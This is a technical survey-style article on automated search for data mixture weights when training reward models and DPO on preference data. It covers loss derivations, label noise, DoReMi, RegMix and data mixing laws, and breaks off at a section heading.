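# Automated search for mixture weights in preference and reward model training

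## Reward models, preference sources and the choice of weights

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it in later stages to give responses that people prefer. These later stages need preference data, which consists of records of which of two responses to the same prompt a judge liked better. The data usually comes from many datasets, which differ in who the judges were, what the prompts are about and how many of the judgements are wrong. Each dataset therefore needs a weight that sets how much it counts in training. Automated search for mixture weights uses an algorithm to choose these weights.

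Several algorithms search for mixture weights for pretraining data. Most search with a small proxy model and then reuse the mixture weights to train a larger main model, which is called cross-scale transfer. Far fewer researchers have searched for mixture weights on preference data. Methods that work for pretraining may not work there, because the loss is different and the datasets are much smaller.

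### Preference pairs and the two losses

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A reward model takes a prompt with one response and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Developers usually build one by adding a linear layer on top of an existing language model. They use its scores as the training signal in reinforcement learning, or to pick the best of several responses.

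The link between scores and preferences comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in the form now standard for language models:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

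Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The Bradley-Terry loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response scores higher by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected response scores higher by 2. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both does not change it.

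The slope of this loss explains why bad labels do so much damage. For each pair, the slope with respect to the score difference has magnitude $\sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$. This is 0.12 for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a margin of 2. If that pair's label is flipped by mistake, the magnitude rises to 0.88, about seven times as large, and training pushes the score difference in the wrong direction.

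Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual aim of reinforcement learning on preferences, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; a constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. For any reward $r$, the best model under that aim is known exactly:

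$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss:

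$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is called the implicit reward. It serves as the score would in a reward model, so DPO fits a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are scaled log-probability ratios. The DPO and reward model losses are both sums over preference pairs, so the problem of how much weight to give each dataset is the same for both.

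### How preference sources differ

A source here is a dataset, or a labelled domain within one, that contributes pairs to training. A single project can use very different sources. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbot answers. They also used labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash model on the same responses, and 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users. For science, mathematics and coding, they used pairs labelled by qualified people or by programs that check an answer against a known truth.

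Each source of preference labels has its own weaknesses. Crowd workers get tired or click without reading. A language model judge is cheap and consistent, but its accuracy limits the quality of the dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that GPT-4, the judge used for several popular datasets, scored only 86.0% on a standard test of preference judgements and favours responses that resemble its own. Specialists do better but cost more. For their own dataset, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science prompts and work experience in software engineering for code. They collected three to five independent judgements per pair and removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely, which left 40,476 pairs. Only 4,918 of these cover science and mathematics.

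In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of bad labels in five public datasets and found that it varied greatly between them.

| Dataset | Labeller | Samples | Estimated label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
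| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab, an automatic tool, produced these counts by looking for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. A dataset with a lot of disagreement over taste can therefore look noisier than it is. Even with a generous allowance for this, the two largest datasets in the table are also the two noisiest, and a developer who simply pools all the data gives them most of the weight.

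A preference source with little noise may still cover the wrong subject. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two collections of preference data, Skywork and Tulu. Skywork helped most with safety and with telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones, while Tulu was better for factual accuracy. Training on both beat training on either alone, on average, for every base model they tried. The best proportions presumably depend on what the reward model is for.

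### Mixture weights and the search problem

Suppose there are $k$ sources $D_1, \dots, D_k$. The mixture weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ are nonnegative numbers that sum to one, where $\alpha_i$ is the share of training that uses source $D_i$. The set of all possible weight vectors $(\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k)$ is called the probability simplex. For three sources, it is a triangle, and each corner corresponds to training on one source alone.

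Take three sources of 100,000, 20,000 and 5,000 pairs. Pooling them gives each a weight in proportion to its size: 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. These are the natural weights. The other common default gives every source the same weight, here one third. Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMixAlign*, find fault with both. Natural weights let the largest dataset dominate whether or not it deserves to, and equal weights spend as much effort on an easy source as on a hard one. (Their paper calls the natural weights "uniform", because every pair counts the same, which can confuse a reader who comes from the pretraining literature.)

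A search needs a measure of success, normally the loss on a target set: a small collection of trusted examples from the domain that matters. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{target}}\big(\theta^*(\alpha)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i L_i(\theta)$$

with $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L_i$ for the average loss on source $i$. This is bilevel optimization, one minimisation nested inside another. The inner problem trains a model with the weights fixed. The outer problem looks for the weights whose trained model has the lowest loss on the target set. The target set never enters the inner problem, so it can influence the model only through the weights.

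Driss and colleagues pose a finer-grained version of the problem, in which each training example has its own data weight that multiplies its loss. They also replace the exact inner minimum with the model that a given training procedure produces after a fixed number of steps. This is closer to practice, since developers often stop training a reward model after one pass over the data. Mixture weights are the special case in which all examples from a source share one data weight. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this data weight as $\alpha_i / |D_i|$, the source's mixture weight divided by its size. With equal mixture weights in the example above, a pair from the smallest source counts 20 times as much as a pair from the largest.

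The outer problem takes a lot of compute because evaluating each set of weights requires a complete training run. The methods differ mainly in how they avoid doing many full-size runs. Some fit a curve to the results of small runs. Others use a signal that takes less compute to obtain, such as excess loss (how far a model's loss on an example exceeds that of a reference model) or a metagradient (the derivative of the final target loss with respect to the data weights).

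### Resampling a source or multiplying its loss

A developer can apply the chosen weights by resampling or by loss weighting. Resampling draws each training pair from source $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. Loss weighting keeps the existing sampling and multiplies the loss of each pair from source $i$ by $\alpha_i / q_i$, where $q_i$ is the share of sampled pairs that come from that source.

Resampling and loss weighting give the same expected loss and gradient. Under resampling, the average loss per draw is $\sum_i \alpha_i L_i$. Under loss weighting, it is $\sum_i q_i \frac{\alpha_i}{q_i} L_i$, which simplifies to the same sum. Tan and colleagues rely on this equivalence because a multiplier is easier to differentiate than a sampling probability.

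Individual training steps can differ considerably, though. In the example, moving from natural to equal weights by loss weighting takes multipliers of about 0.42, 2.1 and 8.3. Most steps are then small, but occasionally a pair from the smallest source produces a very large one. If gradients from the three sources have similar lengths, the average squared gradient is 3.6 times as large as under resampling. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) gives a one-parameter problem in which this matters. With 90% of the draws from one group and 10% from the other, a run with loss weighting could start next to the best solution and still end up at a worse one, while a run with resampling started further away and stayed near the best solution.

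Loss weighting can waste computation too, since a pair with a tiny multiplier takes as much computation to process as any other. Corrado and colleagues measured this in DPO with a method that adjusts the weights during training. They treated 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of a 250-pair coding set as eleven sources. The loss-weighting version drew equally from all eleven, so in one epoch (as many draws as there are pairs) it trained on only about 1,136 safety pairs, and its score for non-toxic output peaked at 90%. The resampling version shifted its draws towards the safety data and reached almost 100%. The set-up is contrived to bring out the difference, but real collections are often just as unbalanced.

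### Small sources run out

Resampling also has a limit. Suppose training makes 125,000 draws from the three sources, which together contain 125,000 pairs. Equal weights give each source about 41,667 draws.

| Source | Pairs | Natural weight | Draws at equal weight | Average appearances per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100,000 | 0.80 | 41,667 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 20,000 | 0.16 | 41,667 | 2.1 |
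| Small | 5,000 | 0.04 | 41,667 | 8.3 |

More than half of the large source goes unused, while each pair in the small one appears about eight times. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of pretraining mixtures, limits such repetition by capping each source's weight. If a run makes $R$ draws and source $i$ holds $N_i$ examples, allowing at most $c$ appearances per example means $\alpha_i \le cN_i/R$. With $c = 1$ and 125,000 draws, the caps in the example equal the natural weights, which leaves nothing to search for. With $c = 4$, the small source's weight can rise to 0.16. A shorter run can also prevent repetition. With 15,000 draws, the sources can have equal weights with no repeats, but 110,000 pairs go unused.

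A rule of thumb for pretraining, from earlier work cited in *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026), is that up to about four passes over a dataset are as good as new data, with diminishing returns after that. Reward models may tolerate less repetition. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when its reward model went over the same data a second time, which it attributes to memorisation. Cohere instead trained once on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then, with a lower learning rate, on 350,000 high-quality ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also tried longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and found a single epoch best. But Malik and colleagues report that eight of their eighteen best reward models were trained for two epochs.

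These reports conflict on the effect of a second pass, and all of them concern passes over a whole dataset. In a mixture only the small source repeats, which may do less harm, but none of the reports supports showing each of its pairs eight times. A cautious developer who allowed two appearances per pair would have to limit the small source to a weight of 0.08, twice its natural share, however good its labels were.

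Loss weighting avoids the repeats, since each pair can appear once with its loss multiplied by 8.3. It does not add information, because the source still holds 5,000 judgements, and the multiplier increases the influence of the mistaken judgements as much as that of the correct ones.

### The cost of tuning by hand

With two or three sources, a developer can try a handful of mixtures and keep the best, but the number of possible mixtures grows quickly as sources are added. If weights are set in steps of 0.1, three sources allow 66 mixtures, five allow 1,001 and ten allow 92,378, and each one needs a training run and an evaluation. Developers therefore rely on rules of thumb and a limited set of comparisons, which Corrado and colleagues consider both expensive and likely to miss good mixtures.

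Developers also have to repeat the search when they add, clean, split or remove datasets, or when a product's requirements change between releases. Chen and colleagues describe this problem from their experience with the Olmo family of open language models, and they test it over five rounds of changes that end with 64 domains. They also found that the number of runs needed can grow more slowly than the number of possible mixtures. When they fitted a simple formula to the results of small pretraining runs, about three runs per domain were enough to find a good mixture, which by their rule means 33 runs for ten domains. The runs can be small as long as the mixtures that do well on a small model also do well on a large one.

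## DoReMi and the loss gap between two small models

Proxy search began with pretraining. In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues trained two 280-million-parameter models to choose the data mixture for an 8-billion-parameter language model. Until then, developers had set pretraining weights by intuition or tuned them on a set of test tasks. Tuning could take thousands of training runs, and the resulting weights might suit only those tasks.

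DoReMi, short for Domain Reweighting with Minimax Optimization, looks for mixture weights that let a model do reasonably well on every source, judged against the loss of another small model. It uses neither test tasks nor a target set.

### The three steps

Developers start the search by training a small reference model in the ordinary way on a default mixture. The model's loss on each source is a rough measure of how hard that source is.

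Next comes the proxy model, which has the same size as the reference and starts from scratch. While it trains, an algorithm adjusts the mixture weights. The two together solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\alpha}\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \big[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the proxy's parameters and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference. The bracket is the excess loss on source $i$. For a given proxy, the maximum puts all the weight on the source with the largest excess loss. For given weights, the minimum trains the proxy on the weighted sources. A minimax search alternates between the two, with one small move on each side per training step. (The machine learning literature calls this version group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO.) The reference model stays frozen, so its loss has no effect on the proxy's gradient. It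 matters only because it changes which sources gain weight.

At each step the algorithm draws a batch with equal shares from all sources and computes the average excess loss $\lambda_i$ on each, counting negative values as zero. It then applies the exponentiated-gradient update:

$$\alpha_i' = \alpha_i\, e^{\eta \lambda_i}, \qquad \alpha_i^{\text{new}} = (1-c)\,\frac{\alpha_i'}{\sum_j \alpha_j'} + \frac{c}{k}$$

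The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move, and the smoothing constant $c$ keeps every weight above zero. Xie and colleagues used $\eta = 1$ and $c = 0.001$ and did little tuning of either.

If three sources have equal weights and excess losses of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, a step size of 1 gives multipliers of 1.350, 1.105 and 1.051, which add up to 3.506. Dividing by that sum gives new weights of about 0.385, 0.315 and 0.300, and the smoothing changes them by less than 0.0001. This shift is modest, but if the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would reach about 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07. Normally the first source's excess loss would fall, because the extra weight helps the proxy learn that source.

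At the end, the algorithm averages the weights over all training steps. Developers discard both small models and train the main model on data resampled with the averaged weights. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the two small runs took 8% as much compute as the main run.

### What the search found in pretraining data

Xie and colleagues tested the method on The Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains. The search raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut the share of arXiv scientific papers from 10.5% to 0.4%. The main model needed 75,000 steps to match the accuracy that a model with the default weights reached in 200,000. By the end, its average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher.

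It also predicted held-out text better in all 22 domains, including those that had lost most of their weight. To explain this surprising result, Xie and colleagues hypothesize that a model needs few examples to learn very predictable text and can learn little from very unpredictable text beyond simple word frequencies. Shifting weight from both to the domains in between would then help, because what the model learns there also improves its predictions in other domains.

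On a second collection with only eight domains, one round of the search produced a model about as accurate as one trained with equal weights. Xie and colleagues then trained a new reference model with the weights from the first round and searched again. The better reference model evidently made a large difference, since the second round matched the accuracy of weights that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

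Enlarging the proxy improved the main model only up to 280 million parameters. With proxies of 70 million, 150 million, 280 million and 1 billion parameters, the main model's average loss across domains was 1.53, 1.52, 1.40 and 1.54, against 1.64 for the default weights. The largest proxy gave more weight to a different collection of web text, and it performed worse in every domain than an ordinary model of the same size. Xie and colleagues suspect the proxy does worse because its training multiplies losses by the domain weights, while the main model's training resamples the data according to them.

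### The lowest loss a noisy source allows

The same search could run on preference data. The reference and the proxy would be small reward models, and $L_i$ would be the average Bradley-Terry loss on source $i$. But preference sources differ widely in label noise, which limits how low the loss can go.

Suppose one response in each pair is clearly better, but a share $p$ of the labels is flipped at random. A model cannot tell from a new pair whether its label is one of the flipped ones. The best it can do is to give the better response a probability of $1-p$, and its average loss is then the entropy of $p$:

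$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Using natural logarithms, the floor is 0.199 nats at $p = 0.05$, 0.611 at $p = 0.3$, and 0.693 for completely random labels. A model that gives both responses equal scores also has a loss of 0.693. To reach the floor at $p = 0.3$, the model must keep the score difference at 0.85. If it raises the difference to 2, its average loss is 0.727, which is higher than the loss from equal scores.

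A noise level of 30% is realistic. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and AI annotators about 64%. Pan and colleagues' noise estimates for public datasets imply loss floors of about 0.23 for UltraFeedback and 0.67 for HH-RLHF. These floors assume that labels flip at random, but real disagreements are partly predictable, so the true floors are probably somewhat lower.

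### Raw loss and excess loss on noisy sources

In an invented example with two sources, the proxy has already learned all it can from the noisy source but still has much to learn from the clean one.

| | Noisy source | Clean source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels flipped | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Loss floor | 0.611 | 0.199 |
| Proxy's current loss | 0.611 | 0.400 |
| Reference model's loss | 0.611 | 0.250 |
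| Excess loss | 0 | 0.150 |
| Reference model's loss after memorising the noisy pairs | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Excess loss with that reference | 0.311 | 0.150 |

A search on raw loss moves weight to the noisy source because its loss is 0.611, compared with 0.400 for the clean source. With equal starting weights and a step size of 1, the noisy source would hold more than 98% of the weight after 20 steps at these losses. More training cannot bring the noisy source's loss below 0.611, so weight would return to the clean source only if the clean source's loss rose above that level, which is close to the loss from guessing.

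Subtracting the reference model's loss removes the floor from the comparison. The noisy source now has an excess loss of zero and the clean one has 0.150, so after 20 steps the clean source would hold about 95% of the weight.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022) prove the point with an even simpler case in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. One source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance. A learner must choose 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate of the average, and its loss is the squared error. On the first source, the expected loss is 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.25 for 0.6. On the second, it is 0.29 for 0.3 and 0.26 for 0.6. A learner that minimises the worst raw loss chooses 0.6, because 0.26 is less than 0.29. But 0.25 of the loss on the second source is noise that no estimate can remove. Compared with the better estimate for each source,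 0.6 adds as much as 0.21 to the loss, while 0.3 never adds more than 0.03. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) similarly shows that in linear regression, noise independent of the inputs can lead worst-case training to a bad model, even though it adds the same constant to every model's loss.

Experiments support the theory. The search lost much of its benefit when Xie and colleagues ran it on the proxy's raw loss. *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) applied the method to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. When the reference model was removed, weight moved towards the noisiest demonstrations. The average success rate fell from 76.2% to 72.4%, and the rate on the worst type of task fell from 68.5% to 54.2%.

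### How a poor reference misleads the search

The last two rows of the table show what happens if the reference model has memorised the noisy pairs. The floor applies only to new pairs. A model that sees the same pair many times can memorise its label, even a wrong one, and its loss on the training pairs then falls below the floor. The proxy has not memorised these pairs yet, so its excess loss on the noisy source is large, and it can close the gap only by memorising the same wrong labels. The search therefore gives the noisy source more weight, which would reach about 96% of the total after 20 steps at the losses in the table.

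This danger is much greater for reward models than for pretraining, because small sources repeat when their weights are high, while most pretraining text appears only once. One remedy is to train the reference model for a single pass with little repetition. Another is to compute both models' losses on pairs that neither has trained on, which requires holding out some data from every source.

Agarwal and Zhang also warn about subtraction. In their example, one model has zero loss on the first source but a loss of 1 on the second, perhaps from overfitting. Its perfect score sets an unrealistic standard for the first source. Judged against that standard, a model with losses of 0.5 and 0.9 beats one with losses of slightly over 0.5 and 0.4. The latter is plainly the better compromise, and comparing raw worst-case losses would select it.

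An undertrained reference model causes the opposite error. If it was trained on only a few pairs from a specialist science source, both small models may have a loss of 0.65 there even though the labels are excellent. The excess loss is then zero, as it would be for a noisy source, and the search gives the data effectively no weight. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reference model competent in every domain.

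DoReMi adds another bias by counting negative excess losses as zero. Suppose the reference has reached the floor on both sources in the table, while the proxy's score differences are too high by 0.5 on half the pairs and too low by 0.5 on the rest. The true excess losses are 0.026 on the noisy source and 0.006 on the clean one. If the algorithm sets negative values to zero pair by pair, as DoReMi does token by token, they become 0.118 and 0.027. This makes the gap between the sources more than four times as wide, in favour of the noisy one. Sima and colleagues keep the negative values, which the exponentiated-gradient update can handle.

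Even an ideal reference protects only against random noise. For example, a judge who always prefers the longer answer produces perfectly consistent labels, so both small models can learn the rule. As long as the proxy's loss on that source is higher than the reference's, the search will give the source more weight. A trusted target set could reveal that the rule is bad, but DoReMi does not use one.

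### Later criticism

Yuan, Lei and colleagues tracked the weights during a DoReMi search in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) and found that the weights oscillated sharply instead of settling. They attribute this to one-pass training, in which each batch contains new text, so the measured losses and the weights jump from step to step. The average weights become reliable only after the search has gone through a large part of the data. Their own method, which learns a probability distribution over the weights, needed about 1/87 as much compute.

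Oscillation could be worse with preference data because each batch has far fewer losses per source. A batch in the original experiments held up to 524,000 tokens, or about 24,000 losses per domain. A reward model batch of 256 pairs from ten sources has about 26 losses per source. A smaller step size would help. Sima and colleagues used 0.01, where Xie and colleagues used 1.

The gains also look smaller in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who trained 1-billion-parameter models on 17 domains of The Pile and averaged the models' scores on 13 tasks.

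| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | 45.75% |
| Web text only | 47.83% |
| DoReMi | 47.94% |
| RegMix, which fits a regression to many small runs | 48.22% |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | 48.50% |

DoReMi beat the hand-set weights by about two points, but so did training only on web text. In a harder test built around computer code and company emails, DoReMi scored 38.18% and RegMix 33.15%, so DoReMi was not always the worse choice despite its instability.

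Other researchers found DoReMi's weights sensitive to the proxy. In *DoGE* (2023), which proposes a rival method, DoReMi gave one web source 27% of the weight with a 60-million-parameter proxy and 38% with an 82-million-parameter one. Chen, Miao and colleagues object in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) that developers must repeat the whole search whenever they change the model, the training set-up or the list of sources.

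Reruns of DoReMi have not always improved results in every domain either. When Liang and colleagues reran the method on 6 billion tokens with a 1.5-billion-parameter main model, the overall loss fell from 4.22 to 4.13, but the loss on computer code rose from 2.64 to 3.42. *Aioli* (2024) found that no existing mixing method consistently beat simple stratified sampling on average test perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

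### Attempts close to DoReMi on reward models

No published study appears to have run DoReMi itself on an explicit reward model, although Corrado and colleagues adapted minimax search to DPO in AutoMixAlign. Two other studies did something close to this, in different ways.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry loss and the worst-case training but produces a robust reward model instead of mixture weights for a later run. A parameter sets how far the data may shift from the training distribution, and the reward model must do well under the worst shift within that distance. With 400,000 training examples, RewardBench scores rose as the distance grew to 0.2 and fell at larger distances.

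*DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns a weight for each data source. It trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, with 2 billion parameters on 15 datasets of questions with images. The model learns from estimates of how often a partial solution leads to the right answer, so it uses squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss. The weights come from bilevel optimization on a separate set of trusted questions. When the reward model picked the best of several solutions, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about two points higher than with a reward model trained without the weights. The paper cites DoReMi as earlier work on weighting domains but does not include it in the main comparison.

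## RegMix, data mixing laws and prediction from many small runs

DoReMi adjusts the weights while one proxy model trains. A developer can instead train many small models, each on its own fixed mixture, and fit a formula that predicts a model's loss from the weights. The formula can then be applied to any other mixture with almost no additional compute. Unlike DoReMi, this approach needs a target set on which to measure the loss.

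### RegMix step by step

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of mixture as a regression problem. The method first draws random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates shares that sum to one, centred on the natural weights. A multiplier between 0.1 and 5 controls the spread. Low values put nearly all the weight on one or two domains, while high values keep mixtures closer to the natural weights. Because of the centring, a tiny domain rarely gets so much weight that a full-size run would exhaust its text.

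RegMix trains a small model on each mixture and records its loss on a target set. The main experiment used 512 models of 1 million parameters, each trained on 1 billion tokens from 17 domains of The Pile. The target set was held-out text from Pile-CC, The Pile's general web text.

The next step is to fit a regression with the 17 weights as inputs and the target loss as output. Liu and colleagues tried a linear formula, $w_0 + \sum_i w_i \alpha_i$, with a penalty on large coefficients, and LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The linear formula's lowest value on the probability simplex always lies at a corner, where a single source has all the weight. Decision trees can also describe a source that stops helping above a certain weight.

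Predicting the loss for a million simulated mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. Liu and colleagues average the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted losses and train the main model on the result. Averaging makes the choice less dependent on errors in any single prediction.

### How well the predictions held up

The method relies on what Liu and colleagues call rank invariance, meaning that if one mixture does better than another on small models, it should also do better on large ones. They checked this with 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each trained on 25 billion tokens with a different mixture. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, which would be 1 for identical orderings, was 0.97 with LightGBM and 0.88 with the linear formula. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture the search recommended had a lower loss than all 64.

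Together, the 512 small runs took about 2% of the compute of one large run and about a tenth of the compute of a DoReMi search. For a fixed budget, more runs were better than longer ones. Prediction accuracy levelled off at about 0.25 billion tokens per run, and 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

The RegMix model averaged 47.3% on 14 language tasks, compared with 46.8% for both DoReMi's weights and training on web text alone, and 45.1% for weights set by hand. Liu and colleagues took DoReMi's weights from the original paper and rescaled them to the 17 available domains, which they admit may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage. In further tests with up to 7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, RegMix beat the hand-set weights on most tasks.

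The choice of target set explains much of this result. Yuan and colleagues found that RegMix put 0.87 of the total weight on Pile-CC, the domain on which it measured success, and 0.02 on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues had chosen Pile-CC because its loss tracked task scores most closely across the 64 large models, though they had expected Wikipedia's loss to do so. The 2% figure doesn't include the compute for those 64 runs, even though the choice of target relied on them.

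A harder test removed Pile-CC from the training data but kept it as the target. The search still found a mixture of the other domains that gave a lower loss on that web text than the baselines. This is closer to the situation of a reward model developer, whose trusted examples often come from outside the training sources.

### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, use a short formula in place of decision trees. For a fixed model size and amount of training, they predict the loss on validation domain $i$ as

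$$L_i(\alpha) = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_{j} t_{ij}\, \alpha_j\Big)$$

The constant $c_i$ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. The positive factor $k_i$ scales the part that the mixture affects. Each $t_{ij}$ describes how training on source $j$ affects the loss on domain $i$, and a negative value means that more of source $j$ lowers that loss.

Ye and colleagues compared four formulas on mixtures of code, books and web text. They fitted each to 24 mixtures and tested it on eight others. The exponential formula's average error on code was 0.037, against 0.88 for random guesses within the observed range. Another formula was about as accurate but needed more coefficients. In a larger fit with five domains, most $t_{ij}$ between different domains were close to zero, though training on dialogue helped with internet text, and training on symbolic data such as code hurt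 performance on prose.

To choose a mixture, a developer gives each validation domain an importance $s_i$ and minimises $\sum_i s_i L_i(\alpha)$. This sum is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, and a standard solver can find the best weights. In an invented example, half the target set is chat and half is code. A chat source with weight $\alpha_1$ gives a chat loss of $0.3 + 0.3e^{-2\alpha_1}$, and a code source with weight $\alpha_2$ gives a code loss of $0.3 + 0.3e^{-\alpha_2}$. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one source to the other doesn't change the weighted loss to first order, so $2e^{-2\alpha_1} = e^{-\alpha_2}$. Since the weights sum to one, $\alpha_1 = (1 + \log 2)/3$, or about 0.56.

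The average loss there is 0.4455, compared with 0.4462 for equal weights, 0.470 for chat alone and 0.505 for code alone. The search helps avoid putting all the weight on one dataset, but the loss changes very little near its minimum.

With only one validation domain, the exponential formula shares the linear formula's defect of putting the best mixture at a corner, because the exponential rises and falls with the sum inside it. A balanced mixture requires at least two validation domains that benefit from different training data. When the makeup of a target set is unknown, Ye and colleagues assume that it contains hidden domains, usually 30, and fit their shares along with the other coefficients.

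### From small runs to a larger model

Ye and colleagues found that the ranking of their 20 test mixtures changed somewhat with model size and training length, so they do not rely on rank invariance. They trained models of 70, 160, 305 and 410 million parameters on each mixture for 30,000 steps. They then extrapolated the loss curves to 100,000 steps, extrapolated those results across model sizes to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the mixing law to the predicted losses.

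The resulting 1-billion-parameter model needed 73% of the steps to match the default mixture's final performance. By the end of training, it was as good as a model trained on the default mixture for 48% more steps. The search cut Common Crawl web text from 67% to 12.5% of the data and raised scientific papers from arXiv from 2.5% to 25%. RegMix and DoReMi, by contrast, had both moved weight towards web text. Both the starting collections and the targets differed. Ye and colleagues measured loss on the whole of The Pile, which includes a lot of specialised text.

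Their search took more than five times as much compute as the run it was meant to improve. This ratio is the number of mixtures, times the ratio of training steps, times the ratio of the small models' combined size to the main model's size, or $20 \times 0.3 \times 0.945 = 5.67$. Ye and colleagues expect a search to take only a fiftieth to a fifth of the main run's compute when the extrapolation covers a much larger gap in scale. That is plausible for pretraining, but a reward model's main run is often too short for such savings.

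### Which formula fits best

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) compares several formulas on the 64 large models from the RegMix experiments. It fits each formula to some of the models and uses it to predict the losses of the rest in all 17 domains.

| Formula | Fitted parameters | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential law | 323 | 6.99% | 0.059 |
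| RegMix with LightGBM | Decision trees | 6.48% | 0.136 |
| BiMix, which uses only a domain's own weight | 34 | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| Additive law | 595 | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Dai and Zheng's law | 85 | 1.53% | 0.034 |

The additive law comes from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* and also includes terms for model size and amount of data. The exponential law has the worst relative error but nearly the same absolute error as the additive law, so its errors are probably concentrated in domains where the loss is low. The comparison puts RegMix at a disadvantage, since decision trees need many examples and the original search had 512.

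Dai and Zheng derive their own formula from a theory of how domains interact. A model has limited capacity, and the specialised skills of different domains compete for it. The model also learns a skill less precisely if it has seen few examples. The predicted loss is

$$L_i(\alpha) \approx c_i\, x_i(\alpha)^{-b_i} + A_i (D\alpha_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

where $x_i$ is the capacity that domain $i$ receives, $D$ is the total amount of training data and $E_i$ is the loss that always remains. If capacity were the only limit, the best training weights would simply equal the importance weights of the target. The second term shifts weight towards domains that are harder to learn. Mixtures from this law gave the best results in four pretraining tests, with models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters.

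For a search with few runs, a law's parameter count matters as much as its error. If ten sources all served as validation domains too, Dai and Zheng's law would have 50 parameters and the additive law would have 210.

### Ways to need fewer runs

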